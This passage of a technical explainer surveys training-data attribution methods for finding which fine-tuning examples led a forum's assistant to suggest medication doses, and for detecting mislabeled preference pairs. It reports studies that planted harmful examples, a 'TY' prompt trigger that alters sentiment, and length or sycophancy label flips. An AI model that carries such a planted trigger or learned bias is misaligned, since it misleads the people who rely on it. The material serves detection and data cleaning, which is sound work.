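The derivation started with weights at a minimum of the average loss. Developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes over the data, partly to avoid overfitting, and at that point the gradient of the average loss isn't zero. If training continued, the weights would keep moving even if no one had deleted an example.

It also relied on the loss having only one minimum, as it does when it is strongly convex (curving upwards in every direction, like a bowl). Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has this property, but neural networks don't. Many settings of their weights can fit the training data equally well, with flat directions between them, and the Hessian has no inverse where a direction is flat. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

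The score is a rate of change at ε = 0, so it is most reliable for tiny changes in emphasis, such as removing one example in 4,000. Removing 400 is a large change, and in the table of five labels, even one deletion produced an error.

Finally, the formula uses only the finished weights. It gives an example the same score whether it came first or last in training, and it ignores the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). This matters if the developer trained on demonstrations first and preference pairs afterwards, because the finished weights may no longer be close to a minimum of the loss on the demonstrations.

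A LoRA adapter makes the Hessian smaller without removing any of these problems. The Gauss-Newton approximation and damping make the formula computable again, but they also change what it estimates.

### What the score estimates instead of deletion

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between an influence estimate and true retraining into five parts. Three of them, which accounted for most of it, are differences in what is being estimated:

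- **Starting point:** the estimate begins at the finished weights, and real retraining at the original ones.
- **Damping:** adding λ has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the finished weights.
- **Unfinished training:** retraining also moves the weights towards a better fit on everything else, and the estimate leaves that movement out.

The other two are ordinary errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from approximating the inverse.

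The researchers then wrote down an objective for which the damped score is a good approximation. They call its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the deletion of one example, it is the set of weights that minimizes:

(1/N) Σⱼ D(new outputs on zⱼ, current outputs on zⱼ) − (1/N) L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs are from the current ones. For the usual language-model loss, the first term has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The second term favors a higher loss on zᵢ, and the third keeps the weights from moving far. Together, they make the model worse at zᵢ while changing everything else as little as possible, and the score predicts how this would affect the target measure.

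To see how much the distinction matters, they trained networks on images of handwritten digits and deleted randomly chosen examples one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each definition of deletion, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
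|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are close to noise, partly because deleting one example among thousands has a tiny effect, which chance differences in training can easily outweigh. Unfinished training contributed the most to the gap in a two-layer language model trained for only ten passes over its data. That experiment is the closest of these to fine-tuning, although the model was very small by current standards.

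Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. I think that's right for drawing up a shortlist, because an example is worth checking if the model can't unlearn it without also becoming less likely to suggest doses. The PBRF gives less support for telling the moderators that deleting the example will fix the assistant. Luo and colleagues, for instance, found that deleting high-scoring examples had weak and inconsistent effects.

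### Following the training run

Other methods follow the training run itself instead of analyzing a minimum. Giving an example more weight changes the update at each step where the model sees it, and later updates amplify or shrink that change. Unrolling tracks these effects through every step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that this technique does not depend on the model having converged. Unrolling also accounts for the order of the data and the length of training.

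A single direction with curvature h shows the difference. Suppose an example pulls with strength 1 at each of K steps, and the learning rate is η. Every step adds η to the movement and multiplies the movement so far by 1 − ηh. After K steps, the total is:

movement = (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the weights move 1.0 along a direction with curvature 1, the same as the undamped influence function gives. Along a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001, they move 9.95, while the undamped influence function gives 1,000 because it describes where the weights would end up if training went on forever.

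Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that damping has nearly the same effect. If λ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, the damped formula gives 0.91 and 9.9 for the two directions. Besides keeping the calculation numerically stable, damping can therefore account for the fact that training stopped, and the developer can calculate a sensible value from her own training settings.

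SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. It needs only a handful of saved copies of the model. With six copies, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. It can also score examples from an earlier training stage separately. Its developers tested it by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and correlating the predicted changes with the real ones. SOURCE did better than influence functions on tasks ranging from small regression problems to a language model with about 120 million weights. It also did better when training stopped after three passes through the data, where influence functions did worse than a simpler gradient method.

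*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It starts from the target measure at the end of training and works backwards through the saved steps, adding up how the emphasis on each example affected the result. The method builds on an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which made such calculations practical for models with up to 2 billion weights.

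In one test close to the forum's situation, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model, with LoRA on instruction data and removed a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while EK-FAC's were no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.995 for a model with 92 million weights fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories.

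MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each target. That is too much for someone who wants separate scores for hundreds of answers. But Chen and colleagues point out that one backward run can handle any weighted sum of targets, so the forum could add up the contrasts for all its violations and run MAGIC only once. That is probably feasible for a LoRA adapter trained on 4,000 examples.

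The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the emphasis on a training example have steady, predictable effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, so the developer may have to adjust hers and train again before she can trace anything. The predictions then apply to that particular run, with its starting weights and data order.

The high correlations also come from tests that deleted examples at random. A random 1% of the forum's data is 40 examples, most of which have nothing to do with doses. The developer would want to delete the 40 highest-scoring examples, which is a much more concentrated change. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, even at random.

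MAGIC computes the derivative exactly but still makes a linear prediction, so near-duplicates would still mask one another's influence. For the five labels, it would give the same predictions as the ordinary influence function, 0.04 for the single 1 and 0.16 for the pair.

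## Scoring by gradient similarity, activations, text or a judge model

Influence functions, SOURCE and MAGIC all estimate how the model would differ if a training example had been given more or less weight in training. Other methods instead score examples by something easier to compute, such as the direction of an example's gradient, the activations it produces in the model, or its wording. Many are fast enough that the forum's developer could run several on her 4,000 examples in a day.

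### Gradient similarity

Without the inverse Hessian, an influence score is just a dot product between two gradients, which has a simple meaning of its own. If the developer takes one training step of size η on an example with gradient g, the weights move by −ηg. A target measure with gradient t then changes by about:

change in target = −η (t · g)

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these changes over the training run. Ideally, their method, TracIn, would include every step that used the example. In practice it uses a few saved copies of the model:

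TracIn score = −Σ ηₖ (tₖ · gₖ), summed over the saved copies k

The developer needs the saved copies and the learning rates, and she gets one number per example. As before, a positive number means the example raised the target. The paper uses the loss on a chosen answer as its target and calls examples that lower this loss "proponents". If the chosen answer is a violation, the proponents are the training examples suspected of causing it.

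In the ideal version of TracIn, the scores of all the examples add up to the total change in the target during training. This makes TracIn treat duplicates differently from influence functions, as the five-label model shows. Suppose the model's weight starts at 0 and one training step of size 1 on all five examples moves it to the mean of the labels. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, each 1 contributes 0.2 and the 0 contributes nothing, which adds up to the output of 0.8. The influence function attributed only 0.04 to each 1. But TracIn doesn't predict the effect of deleting an example either, because removing one of the four 1s lowers the output by 0.05, not 0.2.

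The scores also depend on where training starts. If the weight had started at 1, each 1 in the training data would score 0 and the single 0 would score −0.2. TracIn accounts only for changes during fine-tuning, so it doesn't attribute dose suggestions to any training example if the base model already made them.

The method assumes small steps. Garima and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where the predicted and actual changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978. The ideal version also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. For larger batches, the method splits each step's effect among the examples in the batch. Using only a few saved copies can also reduce accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Late copies are the least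 informative, because gradients shrink as the loss flattens. In the digit experiment, a single copy from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last copy. The developer should therefore save several copies while fine-tuning, before anyone has found a violation.

### Adjusting for the optimizer and for length

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to Adam and uses it to choose training data. Given a few examples of a skill, LESS searches a large collection of instructions for the examples most likely to teach it. Researchers have since used the same scores to trace faults.

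LESS replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take, Γ, and the dot product with a cosine:

LESS score = Σ ηₖ cos(gradient of the loss on the target answer, Γₖ)

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. Xia and colleagues needed this because they average the loss over the words of a response, which gives short responses larger gradients, and a plain dot product would therefore rank them higher. But the cosine ignores the size of an example's gradient, so a demonstration the model already fits well can score as high as one it still fits badly.

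Adam's step depends on earlier gradients, so LESS first trains a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four passes and saves a copy after each pass. It then compresses every gradient to 8,192 numbers. The forum's developer could skip the adapter training and use copies from her own run if she also saved Adam's running averages.

When the target has several subtasks, LESS gives each training example its highest score on any of them. This would suit a forum whose violations fall into distinct groups, such as answers about painkillers and sleeping pills. Averaging over both groups could give a low score to an example that contributed to violations in only one.

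### Activation differences

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, its activations. Xiao and Aranguri compare preference pairs with the violation in this space. Let a(x, y) be the average activation at one layer over the words of response y, when the model reads it after prompt x. For a violating answer v and a compliant answer c to the question q:

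behavior vector b = a(q, v) − a(q, c)

example vector e = a(x, preferred) − a(x, rejected)

score = cos(b, e) = (b · e) / (|b| × |e|)

In their study, v came from the model after DPO training and c from the model before it, but all the activations came from the earlier model. They averaged the behavior vectors of all their queries into one.

In the tired volunteer's ibuprofen pair, the preferred response gives a dose, so e points roughly the same way as b and the score is high. If the volunteer had marked the pair correctly, e would point the opposite way and the score would be negative by the same amount. The text is the same in both cases, so comparing the wording alone would not distinguish them.

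To choose a layer, Xiao and Aranguri added the behavior vector to the earlier model's activations at different layers and compared the effects. At layer 20, this raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and had little effect on requests without one. The forum could run the same test on its base model. If adding the vector doesn't make the model suggest doses, the vector probably represents something else.

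The method assumes that a direction in the activations represents the behavior, and that training on a pair moves the model along that pair's example vector. The calculation doesn't depend on the training run, so a pair would get the same score if the developer had left it out of the training data. The best evidence that the scores still carry some information about causes is that removing high-scoring pairs from OLMo 2's training data made the model comply with harmful requests less often, but that result covers only one behavior in one model family.

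Ranking all 378,341 of OLMo 2's preference pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with a judge model. At the same rates, 4,000 examples would cost about $0.30, $3.40 and $5.30, so the forum doesn't need to choose a method by price.

### Representation gradients

Li and colleagues combine activations with gradients. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the weights, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to make a response more likely. For each example, they join two lists of numbers into a signature:

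signature = [activations at the last word of the prompt, gradient at the first word of the response]

The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and a violation. The first part of each signature summarizes what the model has been asked, and the second describes how the response would shift that summary. Li and colleagues choose the layer where activations differ most from those of the layer before, or the last layer if none stands out. In their ablations, the two parts together worked better than either alone, and averaging over all the words worked worse.

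They tested the method by planting faults in the training data of three models. One dataset had 250 harmful examples among 5,000. In another, 250 examples had the letters "TY" at the start of the prompt as a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Two smaller datasets each had 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples, such as giving Na, the symbol for sodium, as the symbol for silver. The table shows what share of each method's 100 top-ranked examples were planted ones, for Qwen2.5-7B.

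| Planted fault | Random choice | Influence functions | TracIn | LESS | Representation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5% | 10% | 27% | 56% | 98% |
| Trigger | 5% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Silver errors | 10% | 43% | 46% | 23% | 97% |
| Canada errors | 10% | 39% | 44% | 25% | 92% |

The planted examples, as a group, caused the behavior. Models fine-tuned on clean data never made the factual errors in the test, while those trained on the planted data made them in 78% to 87% of cases. The best of the older methods depends on the fault. In the table, LESS is ahead of influence functions on harmful responses but well behind on factual errors. Checking only the top ten examples would have hidden some of these differences. For silver, influence functions got 98% of their top ten right, but their top 100 contained fewer than half of the planted examples.

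The near-perfect scores may be due in large part to how the faults were planted. Harmful requests look unlike ordinary instructions, and in the trigger dataset every faulty example's prompt starts with "TY", so the prompt alone is enough to identify the faulty examples. Half of the signature describes the prompt, and that half would help little with the forum's data, where good and bad demonstrations answer the same questions.

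The other half has a different problem, which is that the forum's violating answer and its compliant version start with the same seven words. At the last layer, the gradient at the first word of the response reflects only the next word, so it doesn't reflect a dose seven words into the answer. Later words do affect the gradient at earlier layers, but less directly. The method probably suits refusals better, because refusals and answers that comply with the request often open with different words.

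Representation gradients can also score each word of a training example, which would help the moderators whichever method makes the shortlist. In one of the silver examples, these scores highlighted the incorrect symbol, "Na". With them, a volunteer reading a 300-word answer about side effects could go straight to the sentence that mentions a starting dose.

### Targeting a concept

*Concept Influence* keeps the influence function, but its target is how strongly the model's activations point in a direction d that represents a trait:

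f = d · a(q, v)

The direction can come from a linear classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. The score is then the usual −t · H⁻¹g, where t is the gradient of f.

The paper derives two shortcuts by leaving parts of this formula out. Dropping the Hessian gives a form of gradient similarity. Dropping the terms that connect weights to activations, and replacing the remaining gradient with a difference between two responses, gives a score known as Projection Difference:

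Projection Difference = d · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y is the training response and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Because y′ takes the place of a rejected response, the forum could also apply activation differences to demonstrations, which don't have one. The simplest version, Vector Filter, leaves out y′ and scores d · a(x, y). It's faster because the model doesn't have to generate answers, but it can't distinguish a demonstration that teaches something new from one that resembles what the model would have said anyway.

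For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and the full method took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions. The times for the full method and ordinary influence functions don't include preparing the inverse Hessian.

The main tests used four datasets (opinions, medical advice, code and grade-school math), each half sound and half deliberately bad. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on them with LoRA, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, trained again, and had a judge model rate the results for "evil" and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. The full method beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Projection Difference reduced Qwen's sycophancy most on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the math errors, which are only remotely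 connected to "evil".

Some of the bad examples had a far larger effect than others. Training on the whole code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1, but training on only its most influential part gave a score about ten times as high.

A dataset that is half bad is easy to search, since a random pick is bad half the time. The paper also used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations in which about 2% to 3% of the data is toxic, none of it planted. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Vector Filter, the crudest method, did best. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that it rated safest gave the same benchmark score with an "evil" score of 0.8. All of these "evil" scores are very low, so the test could show only small differences between the methods.

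The online summary of *Concept Influence* recommends gradient-based methods when the training data and the behavior are far apart, and the shortcuts when they are close. The forum suspects that dose suggestions in the data led to dose suggestions in the answers, so its case is close, and a shortcut may well be enough, provided the direction d represents the rule. If all the violating answers used to find d contain milligram figures and none of the compliant ones do, d may represent milligram figures instead, and the method would then flag every demonstration that quotes a package leaflet. The moderators can reduce this risk by including permitted leaflet quotations among the compliant answers.

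### Word overlap and embeddings

Some methods only compare texts. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, gives a training example points for each word it shares with the violation, with more points for rare words and an adjustment for length. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score is the dot product or cosine of the two lists. Neither method uses the fine-tuned model, so both rely on the assumption that training examples resembling the violation contributed to it.

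As in the grammar experiments, word overlap works best when the behavior depends on particular words. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia summaries and another on literary texts. They traced sentences the models had written, took one training step on the highest-ranked passages, and measured how much the probability of each sentence changed. For Wikipedia, BM25's top passage changed it by 159% on average, compared with 134% for the paper's own method. For the literary texts, where the goal was to find sources of style, BM25's top 20 changed it by 104% and the paper's method by 471%. These results suggest that word overlap should work better for a forum rule about doses than for one about being patient with newcomers.

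The method reverses the usual direction. It briefly trains one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it, then finds the training passages whose losses differ most between the two copies. This works because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. The score is an absolute value, so a high-ranking passage may have made the sentence either more or less likely. The forum would have to keep the sign, or its list of suspect passages would include some of its best demonstrations of following the rules.

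### Different methods, different top tens

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models separately on each of five datasets (general instructions, math, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing) and scored 1,000 training examples for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

Only the two embedding models produced whole rankings that agreed closely, including under a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

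A weaker test measures how well one method's scores predict which of two training examples another method ranks higher. For each test item, the researchers drew 2,000 pairs of examples and trained a simple predictor to guess one method's choice from the difference between the other method's scores, where random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, only combinations of word overlap and embeddings got above 65%. Even within the gradient family, accuracy fell to 56% for LESS-style gradients and influence functions on general instructions, the dataset most like a forum's. The predictor can learn to reverse a ranking, so two methods can do well on this test and still produce very different shortlists.

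Individual cases suggested some reasons. Word overlap often picked up repeated prompt templates. Gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals with statements that information is missing and with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, even when the topics were unrelated. For the forum, such a method might return examples of declining to answer rather than examples about medication.

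Which examples make the top ten therefore depends partly on the method. If two rankings of 4,000 examples were unrelated, their top tens would share an example only about once in 40 comparisons. The study measured how much the methods agreed but not how accurate they were, so the forum can't use it to decide which list to trust.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could keep trying methods until one supports the claim they want to make. In the forum's case, a developer who would rather blame the volunteers than the commercial chatbot she chose could look for a method that ranks the volunteers' demonstrations highest. The members can guard against this by agreeing on the methods, target measure and query set before anyone sees a ranking, and by asking for every ranking the developer computed.

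### Simple baselines in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* tested attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple comparisons of internal states often matched or beat gradient methods.

Llama 3 8B trained on instruction data chosen with LESS scored about the same as with randomly chosen data on two benchmarks and slightly lower on the third. This is much less encouraging than the original LESS results, in which training on a selected 5% of the data often beat training on all of it.

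In the fact-tracing test, the researchers replaced names in the supporting texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that these texts shared fewer words with the answers to be traced. For Llama 3.1-8B, BM25, which matches words, then found 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while gradient cosines and internal states each found 63%.

The filtering test matters most for the forum. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The attribution scores are for Llama 3.1-8B, and the last three rows are for classifiers that read the text without using the fine-tuned model.

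| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states, cosine | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |

Look-alikes considerably lowered every attribution score but hardly affected the classifiers. The forum's data are full of look-alikes, because the demonstrations that teach the rule are answers to members who ask about doses. Some of the developer's best examples will therefore probably appear near the top of any attribution ranking. A contrastive query may help, but the benchmark didn't test one.

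### A judge model that reads the rule

The remaining option is to give a language model the rule and one training example at a time, and ask whether the response breaks the rule. The developer can ask for a short reason and a score from 0 to 100, then rank the examples by score. For a preference pair, the judge scores both responses, and the pair is suspect if the preferred response breaks the rule more badly than the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri ranked pairs this way, although their judge rated toxicity rather than violations of a written rule. Ranking with the judge worked better than ranking by activation differences when they removed 3,000 pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

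The strongest reason to use a judge model is that it avoids attribution's main weaknesses. It can tell a violation from an exemplary answer to a member who mentions a dose she has taken. Its score for an example doesn't fall when the training data contains thirty similar ones. It doesn't need saved copies of the model or a target measure, and the moderators can give it the same notes on borderline cases that they use themselves. They can also check it directly by labeling 200 examples without seeing its verdicts and counting the disagreements.

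This check is essential because a judge can apply the wrong standard. The OLMo 2 pairs that rewarded harmful compliance came from GPT-4o's grades. The classifiers in *DATE-LM* ranged from very good to poor on the same examples, even though those examples involved familiar kinds of harm. Neither study tested a judge on a rule that a community had written.

More fundamentally, a judge evaluates an example's text, not what the model learned from it. A good judge will approve the demonstration that quotes a package leaflet, even if it helped cause the violations. A judge also can't tell which bad examples made the model worse. It would have flagged all the bad advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, including the examples that lowered the rate of misaligned answers.

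The forum could run a judge model on all 4,000 examples and compare its verdicts with one or two attribution rankings. Examples that the judge flags and the moderators confirm need correcting even if their attribution scores are low, because they contradict the rule. Examples that rank high but that the judge does not flag may be false alarms, or they may be defensible answers that taught the assistant the wrong behavior. The moderators will have to read them alongside similar examples to find out which.

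## Finding mislabeled examples

The moderators could find every mislabeled example by reading all 4,000, but this would take about 133 hours at two minutes each. Attribution scores can rank the examples so that the moderators read the most likely errors first. The quality of this ranking depends partly on how the labeling errors arose.

### How rule labels go wrong

Some errors are slips, such as the tired volunteer marking the wrong ibuprofen answer. Others come from the labeling procedure and follow a pattern.

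*MoMoE* is an example of the second kind. GPT-4o had to label each removed Reddit comment with the number of the most likely rule, even if it was uncertain or detected no violation. The 87% accuracy comes from 140 labels that two of the researchers checked by hand. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could be from about 80% to 92%.

A forced choice among rules is always wrong when the comment broke none, and this may not be rare. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities in *The Gray Area*. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because their whole thread was under review. *MoMoE* uses different data, but a forum that turns its own moderation log into labels could have the same problem, so "no rule" should be a permitted answer.

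The forum should also use the last decision in the log as the label, not the first. In 87% of the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues examined, a bot acted first and a person last. Usually, the bot had removed a comment and the person restored it. Some apparent errors are honest disagreements. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reread old comments and disagreed with the original decision in 26% and 28% of cases.

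### The signature of a flipped label

Swapping the responses in a preference pair reverses the direction of its gradient, and the gradient is larger when the model disagrees with the label. If the labels on most of the forum's pairs correctly favor a referral over a dose, a flipped pair will therefore have a large gradient that opposes the others.

To find mislabeled pairs with data attribution, the moderators need a validation set, a query set of pairs that they have labeled carefully and kept out of training. If the target measure is the loss on these pairs, training pairs with flipped labels should have the highest scores, because they tend to raise that loss.

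Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, measured how often gradients conflict in this way. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant, and used a judge model to identify wrong preferences. Early in training, 56.7% of the pairs judged wrong had gradients that opposed the direction the weights later moved, compared with 37.0% of the clean pairs. Because conflicting gradients are also common among clean pairs, they can help rank examples but can't establish that a particular example is mislabeled.

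### Self-influence

An example's influence on its own loss is its self-influence. It needs no validation set:

self-influence = g · H⁻¹g

Self-influence estimates how fast the loss on an example would fall if that example were given more weight in training. In the five-label model with labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the Hessian is 1, the example labeled 1 has a gradient of −0.8 and a self-influence of 0.64. Each example labeled 0 has a gradient of 0.2 and a self-influence of 0.04, one-sixteenth as much.

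In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used self-influence to find wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails. Checking the emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset after fewer checks than going at random or starting with the highest loss. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) explains that a model has to memorize a mislabeled example because it can't infer the label from similar ones.

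The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the same is true of any example that is the only one of its kind. The 1 scores 0.64 whether it's a mistake or a correct label for an unusual case. Suppose only one of the forum's demonstrations involves a member overdosing on tablets, and in it the assistant tells her to call emergency services immediately. That demonstration would probably rank near the top, and deleting it could be dangerous.

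Song and colleagues exempt rare examples from automatic deletion. For each prompt, they list the 15 most similar prompts in the data. An example counts as rare if its prompt appears on at most one other prompt's list. The exemption covered the most isolated 1.5% of prompts and spared only 39 of the 3,873 records that the judge model had flagged as faulty.

Self-influence also fails when the mistakes are consistent. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the 0 has a self-influence of 0.64 and each 1 has 0.04. If the 1s are the mistakes, the ranking lists the only correct label as the most likely error. A volunteer who preferred the answer with a dose in several hundred pairs could produce the same result, because her errors agree with one another.

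A third problem is that self-influence becomes less useful for finding wrong labels once the model has memorized them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify texts, with about 40% of the labels wrong. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the finished models, self-influence had an average AUC of 0.556. The loss did about as well, at 0.564, although *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents self-influence as better grounded in theory than simple measures such as the loss.

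Summing self-influence over several saved copies of the model, as TracIn does, raised the AUC to 0.760. The paper's method reached 0.723 using only the finished model. It compares the pattern of each example's gradient, ignoring its size, with the average pattern for each label, and flags examples that would fit better under a different label. The method could suit a forum's comment classifier, but demonstrations have no fixed set of labels.

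These models made 6 or 20 passes over their data, which gave them many chances to memorize it. In a companion test on images with human labeling errors, the loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two passes and 0.76 after forty. A copy of the forum's model saved early in training may therefore be better for finding errors than the one members use.

### Planted bias in 15,000 preference pairs

Taywon Min and colleagues ran the most relevant test of the validation-set approach in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They added consistent errors, which self-influence tends to miss, to two sets of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

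For the first set, the researchers took a random 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the preferred one. This flipped 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total, because the longer response was often already preferred. For the second set, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how sycophantic each response was on a scale from 1 to 5. Where the preferred response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, the researchers swapped the two, which flipped 4.17% of the labels.

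The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set, using a LoRA adapter and four passes over the data. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs in which people preferred the less sycophantic response. The researchers then used DataInf with compressed gradients to score every training pair by its influence on the validation loss.

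The AUC was 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Four other methods had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.62. Two were based on how confident or undecided the reward model was about a pair, and two on how far the pair's activations were from those of the validation set. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on context.

They also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three examples, then asked them to pick the more helpful and honest response in each pair. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found more of the flipped pairs than either model, beating GPT-4o by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on sycophancy, and Gemini by 25.6% and 11.9%. This is weak evidence against using a judge model today, because both models date from 2024 and the instructions didn't include the standard that the flipped labels broke, whereas the forum would give its judge the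 rule.

In one respect, the length test was also easier than the forum's task, because the researchers knew exactly what kind of error to look for. They had used the number of tokens in each response to choose both which labels to flip and which pairs to put in the validation set.

### How many random pairs look wrong?

The researchers then repeated the analysis with the original labels, without planting any errors. Four people, two of them authors, reread the 100 pairs with the highest scores for length bias. They didn't know which response was labeled as preferred, and they could call a tie. Their judgments differed from the label on 47 pairs and matched it on 38, and they called the other 15 ties.

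As a baseline, the same readers checked 100 random pairs and disagreed with the dataset on 13, compared with 47 of the flagged pairs. For sycophancy, the figures were 33 random pairs and 55 flagged ones, so the ranking made much less difference there, although more of the flagged pairs were wrong.

Song and colleagues provide a second base rate from the same public dataset. For each pair, they show a model one similar pair as an example and measure how much this changes the probability of the recorded preference. They flag pairs whose average change is unusual compared with neighboring pairs. The table gives the share of pairs judged wrong in each study.

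| Pairs | Who judged them | Flagged | Random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias, training data | People | 47% | 13% | 3.6 |
| Sycophancy, training data | People | 55% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Unusual pairs, training data | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 14.9% | 2.2 |
| Unusual pairs, test data | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 18.4% | 1.7 |

The shares for random samples range from 13% to 33%, partly because the samples come from different parts of the dataset and partly because judges differ. When Song and colleagues had three judge models assess the flagged test pairs, any two judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy. A forum with a narrow written rule might have fewer errors than a dataset about general helpfulness, but it can only find out by checking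 a random sample of its own data.

### Whoever writes the validation set defines the errors

Min and colleagues also ran the length test with the same training pairs and reward model but the opposite validation set, made up of pairs in which people had preferred the longer response. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, far below chance. Most of the flipped pairs now ranked near the bottom, among the pairs scored as the best data.

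Correcting the labels had a similar bias. The researchers flipped the highest-scoring 9.84% of pairs, one and a half times as many as they had planted, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the validation pairs with shorter preferred responses rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% for a model trained on the original labels. The researchers suggest that the extra flips corrected biases already in the data. But accuracy on the pairs with longer preferred responses fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below the original 41.8%, so the model may instead have learned to prefer short responses.

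If the forum's developer wrote validation pairs in which the preferred answer never contains a figure, permitted quotations from leaflets would look like errors. The moderators should therefore write or approve the pairs.

The forum wouldn't need many validation pairs. In the experiments, detection stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. The pairs' resemblance to the training data matters more than their number. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with different kinds of prompts and responses, the AUC for length was only 0.620. The forum's validation pairs should therefore come from members' real questions.

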